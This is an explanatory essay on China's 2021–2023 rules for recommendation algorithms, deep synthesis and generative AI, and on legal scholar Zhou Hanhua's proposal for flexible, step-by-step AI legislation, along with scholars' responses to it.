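# Zhou Hanhua on China's generative AI Interim Measures and agile regulation

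## Which AI rules did China adopt between 2021 and 2023, and who is Zhou Hanhua?

China regulates artificial intelligence mainly through narrow rules, each aimed at one kind of online service. Between December 2021 and July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued three sets of rules jointly with other ministries: the Algorithm Provisions on recommendation algorithms, the Deep Synthesis Provisions on synthetic media, and the Interim Measures on generative AI services such as chatbots. Chinese lawyers and political advisers have since debated whether the country also needs a comprehensive AI law. Zhou Hanhua, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), calls for flexible legislation that moves in small steps in his 2024 article *论我国人工智能立法的定位* ("A Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Legislation in China").

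Zhou came to AI from the law of government information and personal data, and was vice president of the CASS Institute of Law in June 2021, according to DigiChina's *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History* (2021), an interview by a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. In 2003 a State Council office commissioned a CASS team, Zhou included, to study the protection of personal information. The team finished an experts' draft of a law in 2005, some fifteen years before the official draft appeared. Zhou also "played a key role" in drafting the national regulations on open government information, as the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese journalism, reported in April 2007. A paper of 2018 set out the idea that Zhou calls incentive compatibility (激励相容): the law should deter abuse, but it should also give companies reasons of their own to protect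 data. In *个人信息保护的法律定位* (2020), Zhou argued that control over one's personal information is a new right in public law, which civil-law categories such as privacy cannot capture. On AI, Zhou was still undecided in the 2021 interview about whether detailed rules should grow out of practice or go straight into a statute, as the European Union was then attempting. (Zhou Hui, whom Cao (2026), in *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*, quotes on AI law, is a different scholar at the same institute.)

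### Where the rules stand in Chinese law

Statutes (法律) are the highest-ranking national instruments relevant here. The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes them, and the president promulgates them. One example is the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国个人信息保护法* (2021), the Personal Information Protection Law. Administrative regulations (行政法规) rank below statutes and are adopted by the State Council, China's cabinet. The State Council's *网络数据安全管理条例* (2024), for example, is a regulation on network data security based on three statutes. Ministries and bodies such as the CAC issue departmental rules (部门规章), which rank one tier lower. All three sets of AI rules are departmental rules, issued as CAC orders No. 9, No. 12 and No. 15. The word used in a title does not reliably indicate rank, because the Interim Measures (办法) are a departmental rule, while the older Internet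 Information Services Management Measures, also 办法, are an administrative regulation.

Because of their rank, each set of rules opens by naming the statutes on which it rests, and a provider that breaks the rules usually faces the penalties in those statutes before any others. Jia and Long (2026), in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, a commentary from the Beijing law firm Han Kun on later draft rules for humanlike chatbots, explain that the regulator has to rely on general laws because China has no statute devoted to AI. A CASS research group published an unofficial draft of such a statute, the Model AI Law, in August 2023. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, contains passages on AI research, ethics and risk monitoring, as Cao reports, but AI is not its main subject. The list of narrow rules has grown to seven sets, one of them still a draft, according to Xie Shipo,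 Ren Zhengqi and Zhou Langxi (2026) in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. The three from 2021 to 2023 are the oldest.

### The Algorithm Provisions

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft of its *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021) in August 2021 and signed the final text on 31 December 2021 with the ministries for industry and for public security and the market regulator. The rules took effect on 1 March 2022. Under Article 2, they apply to anyone in mainland China who uses recommendation algorithms to provide internet information services. "Recommendation" here covers personalised feeds, rankings, search filters, the dispatching of orders to workers, and algorithms that generate or synthesise content. The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the text, as Sheehan (2024) points out in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, although machine learning drives most of the services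 it covers.

Only providers whose services have "public opinion attributes or capacity for social mobilisation" (具有舆论属性或者社会动员能力) have to register their algorithms. The two later sets of rules also use this phrase as a trigger, but none of the three defines it. Xie and Zhao (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, interpret it using rules that the CAC and the police ministry issued in 2018. Those rules list forums, blogs, chat groups, public accounts, short video, livestreaming and similar functions, along with any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or could move people to a particular activity. Xie and Zhao advise companies to read the phrase broadly in practice, since an open audience or a comment function may be enough.

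A provider that meets the test has two duties:

- **Algorithm filing (Article 24).** Within ten working days of starting the service, the provider enters its name, the form of service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the information meant for publication into a CAC database. The authorities have thirty working days to accept a complete file and issue a number, which the provider must then display (Articles 25 and 26). Xie and Zhao put the usual time at two to three months, because officials often ask for corrections.
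- **Security assessment (Article 27).** Here the text refers to other state rules. Under those of 2018, providers assess themselves when they launch a service or feature of the relevant kind, when new technology or a sharp rise in users greatly changes its influence on opinion, when illegal content has spread despite existing safeguards, or when the authorities order it in writing.

Providers must also uphold "mainstream value orientations" and provide for human intervention in front pages and lists of trending topics (Articles 6 and 11). Users have the right to switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags a company uses to profile them (Article 17). Companies may not design algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending (Article 8), or charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits (Article 21). Article 20 protects the pay and rest of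 workers whose orders an algorithm assigns; Sheehan traces it to public anger over a 2020 magazine article about food couriers. In serious cases, companies that fail to file can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Article 31). The Provisions set no fine for failing to carry out a security assessment, because Article 32 leaves that breach to other laws and rules.

### The Deep Synthesis Provisions

"Deep synthesis" (深度合成) is the Chinese regulatory term for what most people now call generative AI, although the original worry was deepfakes. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules on it in January 2022 and signed the final text with the industry and police ministries on 25 November 2022. The rules, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), took effect on 10 January 2023. Article 23 covers technology that uses deep learning, virtual reality or similar methods to make text, images, audio,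 video or virtual scenes, including question-and-answer systems.

These rules cover more of the supply chain than the Algorithm Provisions, binding both the company that offers the service and its "technical supporters", the firms that supply the underlying technology. Article 19 requires providers with public opinion attributes or capacity for social mobilisation to file their algorithms, and technical supporters must follow the same procedure. Xie and Zhao read this as a duty on both the application company and the model company behind it.

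Two articles require security assessments. Article 20 applies the familiar test to each new product, application or function. Article 15 requires a provider or supporter to assess any model or template that generates or edits faces, voices or other biometric information, or that depicts objects or scenes that might involve national security, the national image or the public interest. A face-swapping template can therefore need an assessment even if the service offering it has no forum or comment section.

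Labelling is the best-known duty. Providers must put a technical mark that does not interfere with use on everything their service generates or edits (Article 16). They must add a conspicuous label where the result could mislead the public, as with a cloned voice, a swapped face or a chatbot that writes like a person (Article 17). Nobody may remove the mark or the label (Article 18). Providers must also check users' real identities, review users' inputs and the service's outputs, and correct false information made with the service (Articles 9 to 11). Before a user edits someone's face or voice, the provider must remind the user to inform that person and obtain their separate consent (Article 14).

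Article 13 requires app stores to check whether such apps have the required filings and assessments, which gives the CAC a way to enforce the rules without relying on fines. Xie and Zhao report that on 31 July 2023 one leading store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services and referred their developers to the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

### The Interim Measures

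Seven bodies signed the Interim Measures on 10 July 2023: the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the planning commission, the ministries for education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. Article 2 of the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) limits the Measures to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. A company that offers a model through a programming interface counts as a provider (Article 22). If a foreign service reaches the Chinese public in breach of the rules, the CAC can have others take technical measures against it (Article 20).

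The text does not define "the public", and Xie and Zhao discuss the unclear cases. A tool sold only to businesses may still count as serving the public if a client uses it that way, for instance in a customer-service bot. A test version may count once it has enough users. A firm that uses someone else's model in its own app may itself be a provider.

Article 17 repeats the earlier test for filing and assessment and requires providers to follow the filing procedure in the Algorithm Provisions. Article 12 requires them to follow the Deep Synthesis Provisions on labels. A public chatbot can therefore fall under all three sets of rules. Practice has since gone beyond the wording of Article 17. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, distinguishes algorithm filing from a second filing for large models, which passes from the provincial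 to the national internet office. A third procedure, registration, applies to services that call a model another company has already filed.

What the Interim Measures add is mostly about training and output. Providers must:

- use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for any personal information in the training data (Article 7);
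- train and supervise the people who label data, and check samples of their work (Article 8);
- bear the responsibility of a producer of online content for what the service generates (Article 9), which may not include incitement to subvert the state, extremism, pornography or other content that the law prohibits (Article 4);
- on finding illegal content, stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model by further training or similar means, and report the matter (Article 14);
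- explain the sources, scale and types of training data, the labelling rules and the workings of the algorithm when inspectors ask (Article 19).

### From the April draft to the July text

The CAC had issued a stricter draft on its own on 11 April 2023. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, attribute the revision to comments from industry and the public. Han Kun's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023) compares the two versions article by article.

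The final Interim Measures narrowed the draft's scope. Article 2 of the draft covered both the development and the use of generative AI products that serve the public. The final Article 2 drops development and expressly excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can train a model, and a bank can use one for internal work, without falling under the Interim Measures. The draft was already tied to public services, so the change is partly a clarification, but Duan and colleagues expected it to lighten the burden at the development stage considerably.

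In the draft, Article 3 promised support for home-grown algorithms and frameworks. That passage moved in altered form to Article 6, and the final Article 3 commits the state to "inclusive and prudent" (包容审慎) regulation by category and grade. "Inclusive and prudent" regulation is a Chinese policy principle under which the authorities concentrate on preventing serious harm while leaving a new technology room to develop. Regulation by category and grade means stricter duties for some kinds of service than for others. Article 3 does not set out the categories, and Article 16 leaves the ministries to write them. The idea of grading was not new, since Article 23 of the Algorithm Provisions already provided for grading by influence on opinion, number of users, sensitivity of data and other factors.

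Several specific duties became lighter too:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment and filing | Before any service to the public (Article 6) | Only for services with public opinion attributes or capacity for social mobilisation (Article 17) |
| Training data | Provider guarantees accuracy and diversity (Article 7) | Provider takes effective measures to improve them (Article 7) |
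| Generated content | Must be true and accurate (Article 4) | Provider takes effective measures to raise accuracy and reliability (Article 4) |
| Retraining after prohibited output | Within three months (Article 15) | No deadline (Article 14) |
| Users' real names | Required (Article 9) | No requirement |

Two of these concessions are smaller than they look. If companies must read the public-opinion test as broadly as Xie and Zhao suggest, most popular chatbots still need an assessment and a filing. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, inferred that people could now use such services anonymously, but they left out Article 9 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which still requires providers to verify identities. Duan and colleagues were more careful and warned that other rules might still impose real-name duties.

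The final version also softened the penalties. Under both versions, the authorities first apply the penalties in existing statutes. For breaches that no statute or administrative regulation covers, Article 20 of the draft allowed warnings and orders to correct, and in serious cases suspension or termination of the service together with a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The final Article 21 keeps the warnings, orders and suspension but drops the fine and the power to terminate. A provider that breaks the Personal Information Protection Law while training a model still faces every penalty in that law. One that fails to file its algorithm may still face the same fine under the Algorithm Provisions, which cover generative algorithms.

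## Why does Zhou object to regulating AI as online content?

In the 2024 article, Zhou distinguishes two "legislative positions" (立法定位) that AI has acquired in China, one as information content to be managed and the other as technology and industry to be developed. Zhou argues that the first puts a productive force under controls made for what Marxists call the superstructure, which makes mismatches between the rules and what they regulate hard to avoid. This account is based on the article's abstract, in which Zhou mentions "various mismatches" (各种错配现象) without listing them and names none of the three sets of rules. Searches found no dated comments by Zhou on the Algorithm Provisions or the April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures.

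### Productive forces and the superstructure

Karl Marx set out the theory behind these terms in the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859). Productive forces are the labour, tools and technical knowledge people use to make things. Relations of production, such as the ownership of land and factories, make up the economic base of a society. The superstructure, which includes law, the state, and political and religious ideas, rests on that base. Marx argued that productive forces grow until the existing relations of production hold them back, and that the base then changes and the superstructure with it.

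This is official doctrine in China, where the Communist Party justifies its rule partly by the growth of the productive forces. Saying that a regulation holds them back is therefore a serious criticism, and a scholar can make it without disputing the party's authority over speech.

The phrase "new quality productive forces" adds weight to the charge. Xi Jinping introduced it in September 2023, two months after the Interim Measures came out. Zhang Jinming (2025), in *论人工智能时代新质生产力对当代资本主义生产关系的消解与重塑*, presents the concept as a development of Marx's theory for an age in which the most advanced technology drives production. Yang Xiujun (2024), in *习近平关于人工智能重要论述的形成逻辑、核心要义及实践方略*, a study of Xi's statements on AI, argues that these forces should guide AI development in China. By July 2026 the link between AI and these forces was routine enough that the reporter Chen Lei (2026) opened *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*,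 an interview article in the state newspaper *Legal Daily*, by calling AI an important engine of new quality productive forces.

However, calling AI a productive force does not settle how to regulate it. In *生成式人工智能的智慧监管*, Zhang Shuhua and Zhang Xiatian (2025) describe generative AI as a core element of new quality productive forces, but still count content among its five layers of risk, alongside inputs, technology, industry and development. (Zhang Shuhua heads the political science institute at CASS.) The theory also has a difficulty, because law itself belongs to the superstructure. Any AI statute, even one that only subsidised chips, would therefore bring a productive force under superstructure management. Zhou's objection makes more sense if it concerns only the controls the state designed for publishing and public opinion.

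### Earlier versions of the complaint

Other Chinese lawyers had described such mismatches more concretely in 2023, when the stricter April draft of the Interim Measures was open for comment. In *A Red Flag?*, Abiri and Huang (2023) summarise a seminar on the draft that a Chinese newspaper reported that May. Xu Ke of the University of International Business and Economics argued there that regulators who treat general-purpose AI only as online content may end up with tools that do not suit their objectives, because its risks vary by use. Xu also thought that the draft's requirements for every stage of production ignored how the technology works. A developer can hardly ensure that all pre-training data are lawful, and a particular output cannot be traced directly to an item in the data. A website can delete an illegal article, but a language model generates each answer anew, so its provider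 has to filter the outputs or retrain the model, and neither method is certain to work.

Su Yu of the People's Public Security University counted six overlapping layers of protection in the draft, including limits on training data, control of outputs and the provider's responsibility as a content producer. Su thought some were redundant. It is unclear whether Zhou shares these criticisms. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法*, come closer to the general point about classification. They list unclear goals first among five problems in Chinese AI legislation, and warn that treating everything as a security matter (泛安全化) could harm innovation.

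### How far the Interim Measures fit the charge

The strongest support for Zhou's objection in the Interim Measures is the first item of Article 4, which combines a duty to uphold socialist core values with a list of prohibited content. The public-opinion test in Article 17 also supports the objection, because it does not depend on a model's technical capability or the physical or financial damage the model could do.

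Article 9 gives providers the responsibility of "producers of online information content", a category from the CAC's December 2019 rules on the online information "ecosystem". Abiri and Huang explain that under those rules producers may not create or spread illegal information and must also guard against material that is merely unwholesome, such as exaggerated headlines and gossip about scandals. The category suits people who write and post things better than it suits a company whose model generates millions of answers that no employee has read.

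The liability attached to this role may also be strict. Abiri and Huang argue that where Chinese law demands "effective measures", officials often judge by the result, and the Interim Measures contain no exemption for a provider that took reasonable care. Wang Liming, a civil-law scholar who helped draft the Civil Code, had argued at the 2023 seminar for reducing liability where the limits of the technology make a flaw unavoidable, but the final text does not include such a rule.

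Studies of the draft and of the final text agree that content was the main concern. Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (2023), wrote that the main risk the CAC foresaw in the draft was the manipulation of public opinion through sensitive or false information. *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* describes the aims of the final version as concerning "information content safety and security" in particular.

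Yet the Interim Measures also contain Zhou's second position, and give it more space than the earlier rules did. Article 1 of the Algorithm Provisions lists the promotion of socialist core values among its purposes and the general regulation on internet information services among its legal bases. Article 1 of the Interim Measures starts with the "healthy development" of generative AI and names the Science and Technology Progress Law instead of that regulation. Duan and colleagues took the new legal basis as a sign that the state wanted to encourage innovation. Article 3 promises inclusive and prudent regulation and gives development and security equal weight. Article 6 supports home-grown technology, shared computing power and the orderly opening of public data for training.

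These promises are weaker than the duties. Articles 5 and 6 "encourage", "support" and "promote", but they set no deadlines for ministries and give companies no entitlements. Article 5 also calls for "positive and healthy" content. Article 2's exemption for research and internal use has a more definite legal effect. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, calls the change from the April draft a sharp turn towards innovation. Angela Huyue Zhang (2023), in *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand*, went further and argued that the government was using the Measures to strengthen the industry.

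Much of the Interim Measures fits neither of Zhou's two positions. Providers must prevent discrimination, refrain from unfair competition (Article 4), keep minors from becoming dependent on the service (Article 10) and protect what users type into it (Article 11). These duties protect individuals and fair markets, and moving AI from content law to industrial law would not settle who should enforce them.

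### The same model in a hospital and in a public chatbot

Suppose a hospital runs a language model on its own servers to summarise patient records for its doctors. Only staff can use it, so under Article 2 the hospital falls outside the Interim Measures. It does not have to make a filing under Article 17 and has no duty under Article 9 as a producer of online content. The Personal Information Protection Law still applies to the patients' records, as does the ordinary law on medical treatment to the doctors.

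If the hospital puts the same model into an app where anyone can ask about symptoms, it becomes a provider and is responsible for the model's output as a content producer. It must publish the service's intended users and uses (Article 10), and it must stop, correct and report illegal output (Article 14). It also needs a permit if medical law requires one for such a service (Article 23).

The public-opinion test determines whether the app also needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing. Abiri and Huang suggest that the test may not cover a tool that can only plan trips, and a symptom checker seems similar. Under the broad reading that Xie and Zhao recommend, though, the app may well need both.

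In both settings the worst likely error is medical, such as a dose ten times too high. The Interim Measures do not apply to that error on the ward. In the app, Article 4 requires only effective measures to make answers more accurate and reliable, though it also contains a long list of political and moral prohibitions that few patients will ever prompt the app to break. "Mismatch" is a fair word for this, because the duties depend on who can use the model and hardly at all on the harm a wrong answer could cause. Health regulators could narrow the gap, since Article 16 requires the responsible ministries to write rules for particular sectors.

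The hospital is also evidence against Zhou, because the Interim Measures do not cover its internal use of AI, which is plainly productive. The content rules may still affect that use through the hospital's supplier. Abiri and Huang interpret "the public" as any group of users that is not fixed in advance, including companies. A developer that sells access to anyone may therefore be a provider even when the hospital is not. It would then have to correct its model after illegal output, and would have little commercial reason to maintain a separate uncorrected version for hospitals. It is less clear whether the rules cover a service shared by a closed group of hospitals. Commenting on the draft Measures, Sun and Zeng raised the similar case of a service open only to certain public institutions, and the final text did not settle it.

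### The case for regulating content

Abiri and Huang defend content regulation on political grounds, arguing that generative AI can produce plausible falsehoods in bulk, which threatens any government and especially one committed to controlling information. They also find the older Deep Synthesis Provisions inadequate for chatbots, because those rules assume that a user supplies specific material and a tool alters it. A chatbot user has much less control over the result, so in their view the state has reason to supervise the training data and the generation of answers too. They cite the criminal-law scholar Liu Yanhong, who warned that ChatGPT could produce false information that evades monitoring systems, strengthen users' prejudices and erode social trust.

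They conclude that Chinese regulators chose to slow generative AI down, and they welcome the choice because it might ease an international race to build more powerful systems. If the regulators did choose this, "mismatch" is the wrong word for what they did, because content controls suit an authority that wants to control content. Zhou's real dispute would then be with that aim.

There is little evidence of a deliberate slowdown, however. Abiri and Huang infer the intention mainly from the text of the Interim Measures, which Angela Huyue Zhang read as a government's attempt to help the industry. In an interview published as Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), the governance researcher Yao Xu said nearly 800 models had been filed under the Measures, which makes it less plausible that they slowed the industry as a whole.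 But that figure does not show how many more companies would have launched models without the filing requirement, or how much the requirement delayed the models that were filed.

Zhang Linghan (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, defends the content rules on grounds that do not depend on any wish to slow the industry. Zhang says regulators acted when particular applications began to cause social concern, and that one of the earliest problems came from online platforms' recommendation algorithms. On this account, the content rules would be a response to harms that people had already noticed. This explains why China began with such rules, but it is a weaker reason to apply them to models that do other work.

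Zhang Yan and Zhang Cicheng (2025), in *Logic and Pathways of Content Governance of Generative AI*, argue that generative AI is both a medium of communication and basic infrastructure. In their view, the state should act early against discriminatory, false or harmful output because AI is a medium. But it is also infrastructure, so content rules need limits, or they will make the technology less useful and hold back Chinese companies. Like Zhou, they are dissatisfied with the present rules, which they call "piecemeal" and poorly connected. They would regulate companies according to their role, with mostly soft law for developers before any harm occurs and mostly binding law, with penalties afterwards, for those who apply the technology.

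Their argument weakens Zhou's claim that regulating AI as online content is wrong for AI in general. A public chatbot delivers text to readers, and defamatory or discriminatory text can hurt them even if the model is productive in other uses. Zhou's objection remains strong where a model produces nothing for the public, as in research or hospital care, and where content duties shape a model that companies also use for other work.

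Content law may not be the main obstacle to the industry. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at Zhou's institute, told Chen in 2026 that the departmental rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI had dealt with new problems promptly. Zhi thinks the gaps in the rules that most constrain the industry concern the lawful use of training data and the ownership, trading and profits of data.

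## What does Zhou propose instead?

In the 2024 article, Zhou first proposes that the law reclassify AI as frontier technology and a new quality productive force. Zhou would then have lawmakers settle the basic principles of safety and development, and make, amend, repeal and interpret rules (立改废释) in each branch of law. Zhou calls the result a paradigm change in the rule of law.

The term 部门法 in the Chinese abstract means branches of law, such as civil, criminal and administrative law. Under Zhou's plan, civil law would cover liability for a faulty model and administrative law would cover permits. The English abstract misleadingly translates the term as "laws by different departments", which suggests that each ministry should write its own AI rules, roughly what China already has.

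Ding Xiaodong of Renmin University proposes a similar approach in *人工智能风险的法律规制* (2024), a study of the European Union's AI Act. Ding wants the state to supervise AI risks by industry and by existing legal relationships, and to regulate the users of AI or the products that contain it. Developers would mostly regulate themselves, except where national security or major public safety is at stake. Companies would be liable under tort law for harm they cause. If the hospital model got a dose wrong, medical regulators and the courts would handle most of the response. Zhou's abstract is less detailed, and Zhou may not share Ding's trust in self-regulation.

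### Asymmetry

Zhou gives asymmetry (非对称性) as the reason for the new classification. Zhou writes that the law has to place AI among frontier technologies and productive forces to reflect the asymmetric character of AI law. Asymmetry is one of the article's four keywords, but in the abstract Zhou doesn't define it or say which two things are out of balance, so this step in the argument is hard to assess.

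### Removing rules as well as adding them

Zhou wants the state to remove "rules and practices" (规定与做法) that hinder AI, and to establish ideas, norms and institutions that promote its safety and development. The first proposal follows from Zhou's complaint about mismatched content controls. If those controls do hold AI back, promising support in a new law would not remove them, just as the promises in the Interim Measures have not. Practices matter too, because officials can burden a company through how they apply a rule as well as through its text.

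An older dispute shows how an unrevised rule can penalize a new kind of business. Liu Quan of the Central University of Finance and Economics recounts it in *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑* (2022). Transport officials in Jinan fined a driver, Chen Chao, 20,000 yuan for carrying passengers through a ride-hailing app without a taxi permit. The appeal court agreed that Chen had broken the rules. It also reasoned that the service met a social need and that its harm should be judged partly by public feeling, so it cancelled his penalty but left the permit rule in place.

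New rules did not solve the problem either. In 2016 seven ministries required separate licences for the ride-hailing platform, the driver and the car, and some cities added conditions on the driver's household registration and education or the car's engine size. Many drivers carried on without the licences. Rules written for a new technology can therefore hinder it as much as older rules do, which is a reason to keep reviewing both.

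Zhou's abstract contains no test for deciding which rules to repeal. A company may call any costly duty a hindrance, including one that protects patients or children. Liu offers a four-step analysis that could serve as a test: officials set a reasonable aim, identify measures that serve it, pick the one that burdens companies least among those that work equally well, and check that its costs are proportionate to its benefits. Liu concedes that the result still depends on judgement, and therefore proposes publishing the analysis so that the public can challenge it.

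### Why small steps?

Zhou proposes that AI law stay flexible and advance in "small, quick steps" (小步快跑), a phrase Chinese technology companies use for releasing a product early and improving it in short cycles. Zhou argues that a "one-size-fits-all" (一刀切) law could do damage that is hard to undo.

Legislatures can amend statutes, so the damage Zhou fears presumably happens before they do. Amendment can take years. The Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress first amended it in 2025. Companies that closed or moved abroad in the meantime might not come back.

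Zhou gives no example in the abstract, but Liu describes a possible one. In 2017 seven Chinese agencies ordered an immediate stop to all initial coin offerings, in which start-ups raise money by selling digital tokens. Germany judged offerings case by case, while Singapore and Australia classified tokens by the rights they gave buyers. Liu accepts that the offerings attracted fraud and money laundering but doubts that a total ban was the best answer.

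Liu's other cases support the opposite conclusion. China's first online lending platform, Paipaidai, opened in 2007 under lenient supervision. Peer-to-peer lending then grew with few controls until platforms failed in large numbers in 2018 and investors lost heavily. The Supreme People's Court issued its first judicial interpretation on facial recognition in July 2021, and the Personal Information Protection Law followed in August. By then, companies had already collected a great deal of facial data, which, unlike a password, can't be changed after a leak.

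The risk of irreversible damage is therefore a reason to avoid acting too late as well as too broadly. It supports Zhou's method of small steps only if those steps are quick. A legislature that takes them slowly may end up with both a patchwork of rules and losses like those from peer-to-peer lending.

Others in China favour the same pace, sometimes for different reasons. Yao Xu used the "small steps" slogan in the Fudan University interview. Zhi Zhenfeng told Chen that China has so far followed a "small, quick and nimble" (小快灵) approach, dealing first with urgent problems and matters ripe for legislation. Zhi's main worry is that a comprehensive law would try to cover everything and end up as empty principles. This is nearly the opposite of Zhou's fear, since a law of empty principles would do little irreversible harm. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that a speaker named Wang also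 recommended "small, flexible, and fast" lawmaking. Wang suggested that judicial interpretations, one of the four tools on Zhou's list, could settle questions such as the fair use of copyrighted works in training.

### Is this agile governance?

Zhou's proposal resembles "agile governance" (敏捷治理) and "inclusive and prudent regulation" (包容审慎监管) but differs from both. Zhou uses neither term in the paper's abstract.

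The international idea of agile governance goes back to the World Economic Forum's *Agile Governance* (2018), a white paper on policy-making for fast-changing technologies. Hua's *Agile Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China* quotes its definition of agile governance as "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policy-making", in which governments share the work with other parties. The approach is meant to solve the "pacing problem", the tendency of legislation to lag behind technology. The Chinese government called for agile governance in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and a national standards committee made it a principle of an AI safety framework in September 2024. Wang Songlei's *迈向敏捷治理* (2025) describes its features as balancing many interests, responding flexibly, adjusting constantly and cooperating.

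Zhou's small steps match the adaptive part of this definition, but the abstract doesn't mention sharing power, and all four of the tools it describes belong to the state. A government could follow Zhou's method without consulting outsiders, though it would probably have more trouble learning which rules hinder AI.

Liu traces the separate history of inclusive and prudent regulation, a Chinese policy. In May 2016 the State Council told officials to observe new internet businesses whose future was unclear before regulating them, and to supervise high-risk ones strictly. The full phrase appeared in a State Council document in January 2017 and became law in January 2020, in Article 55 of the regulation on the business environment. Some local authorities set fixed observation periods under the policy. Jilin province, for instance, offered new kinds of company one to two years.

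This policy mainly concerns when officials should step in and how strictly they should enforce the law, while Zhou's proposal concerns how legislators should structure it. A law's structure doesn't determine how strict regulation is, because a narrow rule that a ministry makes quickly may still be harsh, and officials may enforce a broad statute gently.

Zhou's earlier work is closer to the policy of inclusive and prudent regulation. To support that policy, Liu quotes a 2019 article in which Zhou wrote that traditional government management lagged behind technology and business models. Liu also quotes Zhou's 2018 paper on incentive compatibility. Neither quotation contains the term "inclusive and prudent".

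### What China did after the article

Three later measures show how far Chinese practice has moved in the same direction. They don't show that Zhou influenced this change, because step-by-step lawmaking already had other supporters and China had issued its three sets of AI rules from 2021 to 2023 one at a time.

In March 2025 the CAC and three other bodies issued measures on labelling AI-generated content, which build on the Deep Synthesis Provisions and have been in force since 1 September 2025. Providers must add visible labels and write a hidden label into a file's metadata. Platforms that spread content must check for the metadata and tell users when something is, or may be, AI-generated. The measures fit Zhou's method because they are narrow and fill in details of an existing duty. But they extend content management to more companies, which conflicts with the change of classification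 that Zhou wants.

The October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law is the closest match. The Standing Committee revised an existing statute, and the new Article 20 treats AI mainly as a technology to develop. It covers research, ethics and risk monitoring, and commits the state to supporting key technologies such as algorithms and to building up training data and computing power. Zhi considers the new provisions a solid legal basis for trustworthy, reliable and controllable AI. That seems generous, because Article 20 sets goals for the state but gives companies no specific duties or enforceable rights.

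The 2026 measures on human-like AI services began as a draft that the CAC published in December 2025. The draft covered products that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally, such as companion chatbots. Providers would have to remind users that they were talking to a machine, show a notice after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over when a user clearly spoke of suicide. With this draft, the CAC responded quickly to one kind of service, as Zhou's method requires. The draft also contained the usual list of prohibited content, but its most distinctive duties guard against dependence and self-harm, and it would be odd to call those publishing controls or industrial policy.

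All three added provisions, and none did much to remove rules that hinder AI, which is the other half of Zhou's programme.

### Gaps, overlaps and uncertainty

Wang Yi, who also works at the CASS Institute of Law, directly criticizes the branch-by-branch approach in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026). Wang argues that China's AI rules are scattered across branches of law without a common purpose, leaving some matters with no rules and others with several supervisors. Wang proposes a dedicated AI law with trust as its central aim. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei also list the lack of a clear regulator among their five problems.

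The overlapping duties on public chatbots, including the confusing ones on real names, support part of this criticism. Zhou's plan could make the problem worse, since more branches of law would contain AI rules. Zhou's basic principles of safety and development might keep those rules consistent, but they are too general for a company to use them to decide which of two conflicting duties comes first.

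Ji Weidong and Zhao Zerui, in *法律如何实现动态治理* (2025), question whether flexibility requires separate rules. They agree that AI is too uncertain for static regulation and fault the European Union, the United States and Japan for using law as an instrument of static regulation, yet they would build dynamic governance into a unified Chinese statute. Lin Huanmin makes a compatible proposal in *论人工智能立法的基本路径* (2024), in which an AI law would set out abstract rights and duties and regulators would adjust the details through experiments and delegated legislation. If such a statute can work, Zhou's warning applies to uniform rules but not to every unified law. Mei Xiaying is more doubtful, and in *人工智能立法的基本问题* (2025) thinks the time for a unified law has not fully come, partly because lawmakers have not yet changed how they think about the technology.

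Leniency creates a different kind of uncertainty. Liu, who supports inclusive and prudent regulation, admits that the phrase is legally vague and that officials may treat similar violations quite differently. Treatment may also vary between regions. Officials who expect blame for any accident have a motive to regulate too strictly, even under a lenient policy. A 2024 article, *包容审慎监管的行政法理与中国实践*, similarly concludes that local practice often fails to balance leniency with caution. A company deciding whether to spend years on a product may prefer a strict but predictable rule to a lenient one that officials might suddenly abandon.

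Even Zhi, who defends the small, quick approach, wants to move algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment from departmental rules into higher-ranking law, to give them more authority and make enforcement more effective. Zhou's method allows for this because it includes amending statutes.

### Regulatory sandboxes

One way to address these objections is a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which a company tests a product under relaxed rules while the regulator watches. The company can experiment with less fear of heavy penalties, and the regulator learns what the permanent rules should contain. Liu dates the model to Britain's financial regulator in 2015. China's central bank began a pilot for financial technology in 2019, and five Chinese agencies announced a sandbox for vehicle safety in February 2022. The CAC's December 2025 draft on human-like services encouraged providers to test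 their products on a sandbox platform. Sandboxes do not appear in Zhou's abstract, but they fit the idea of small steps.

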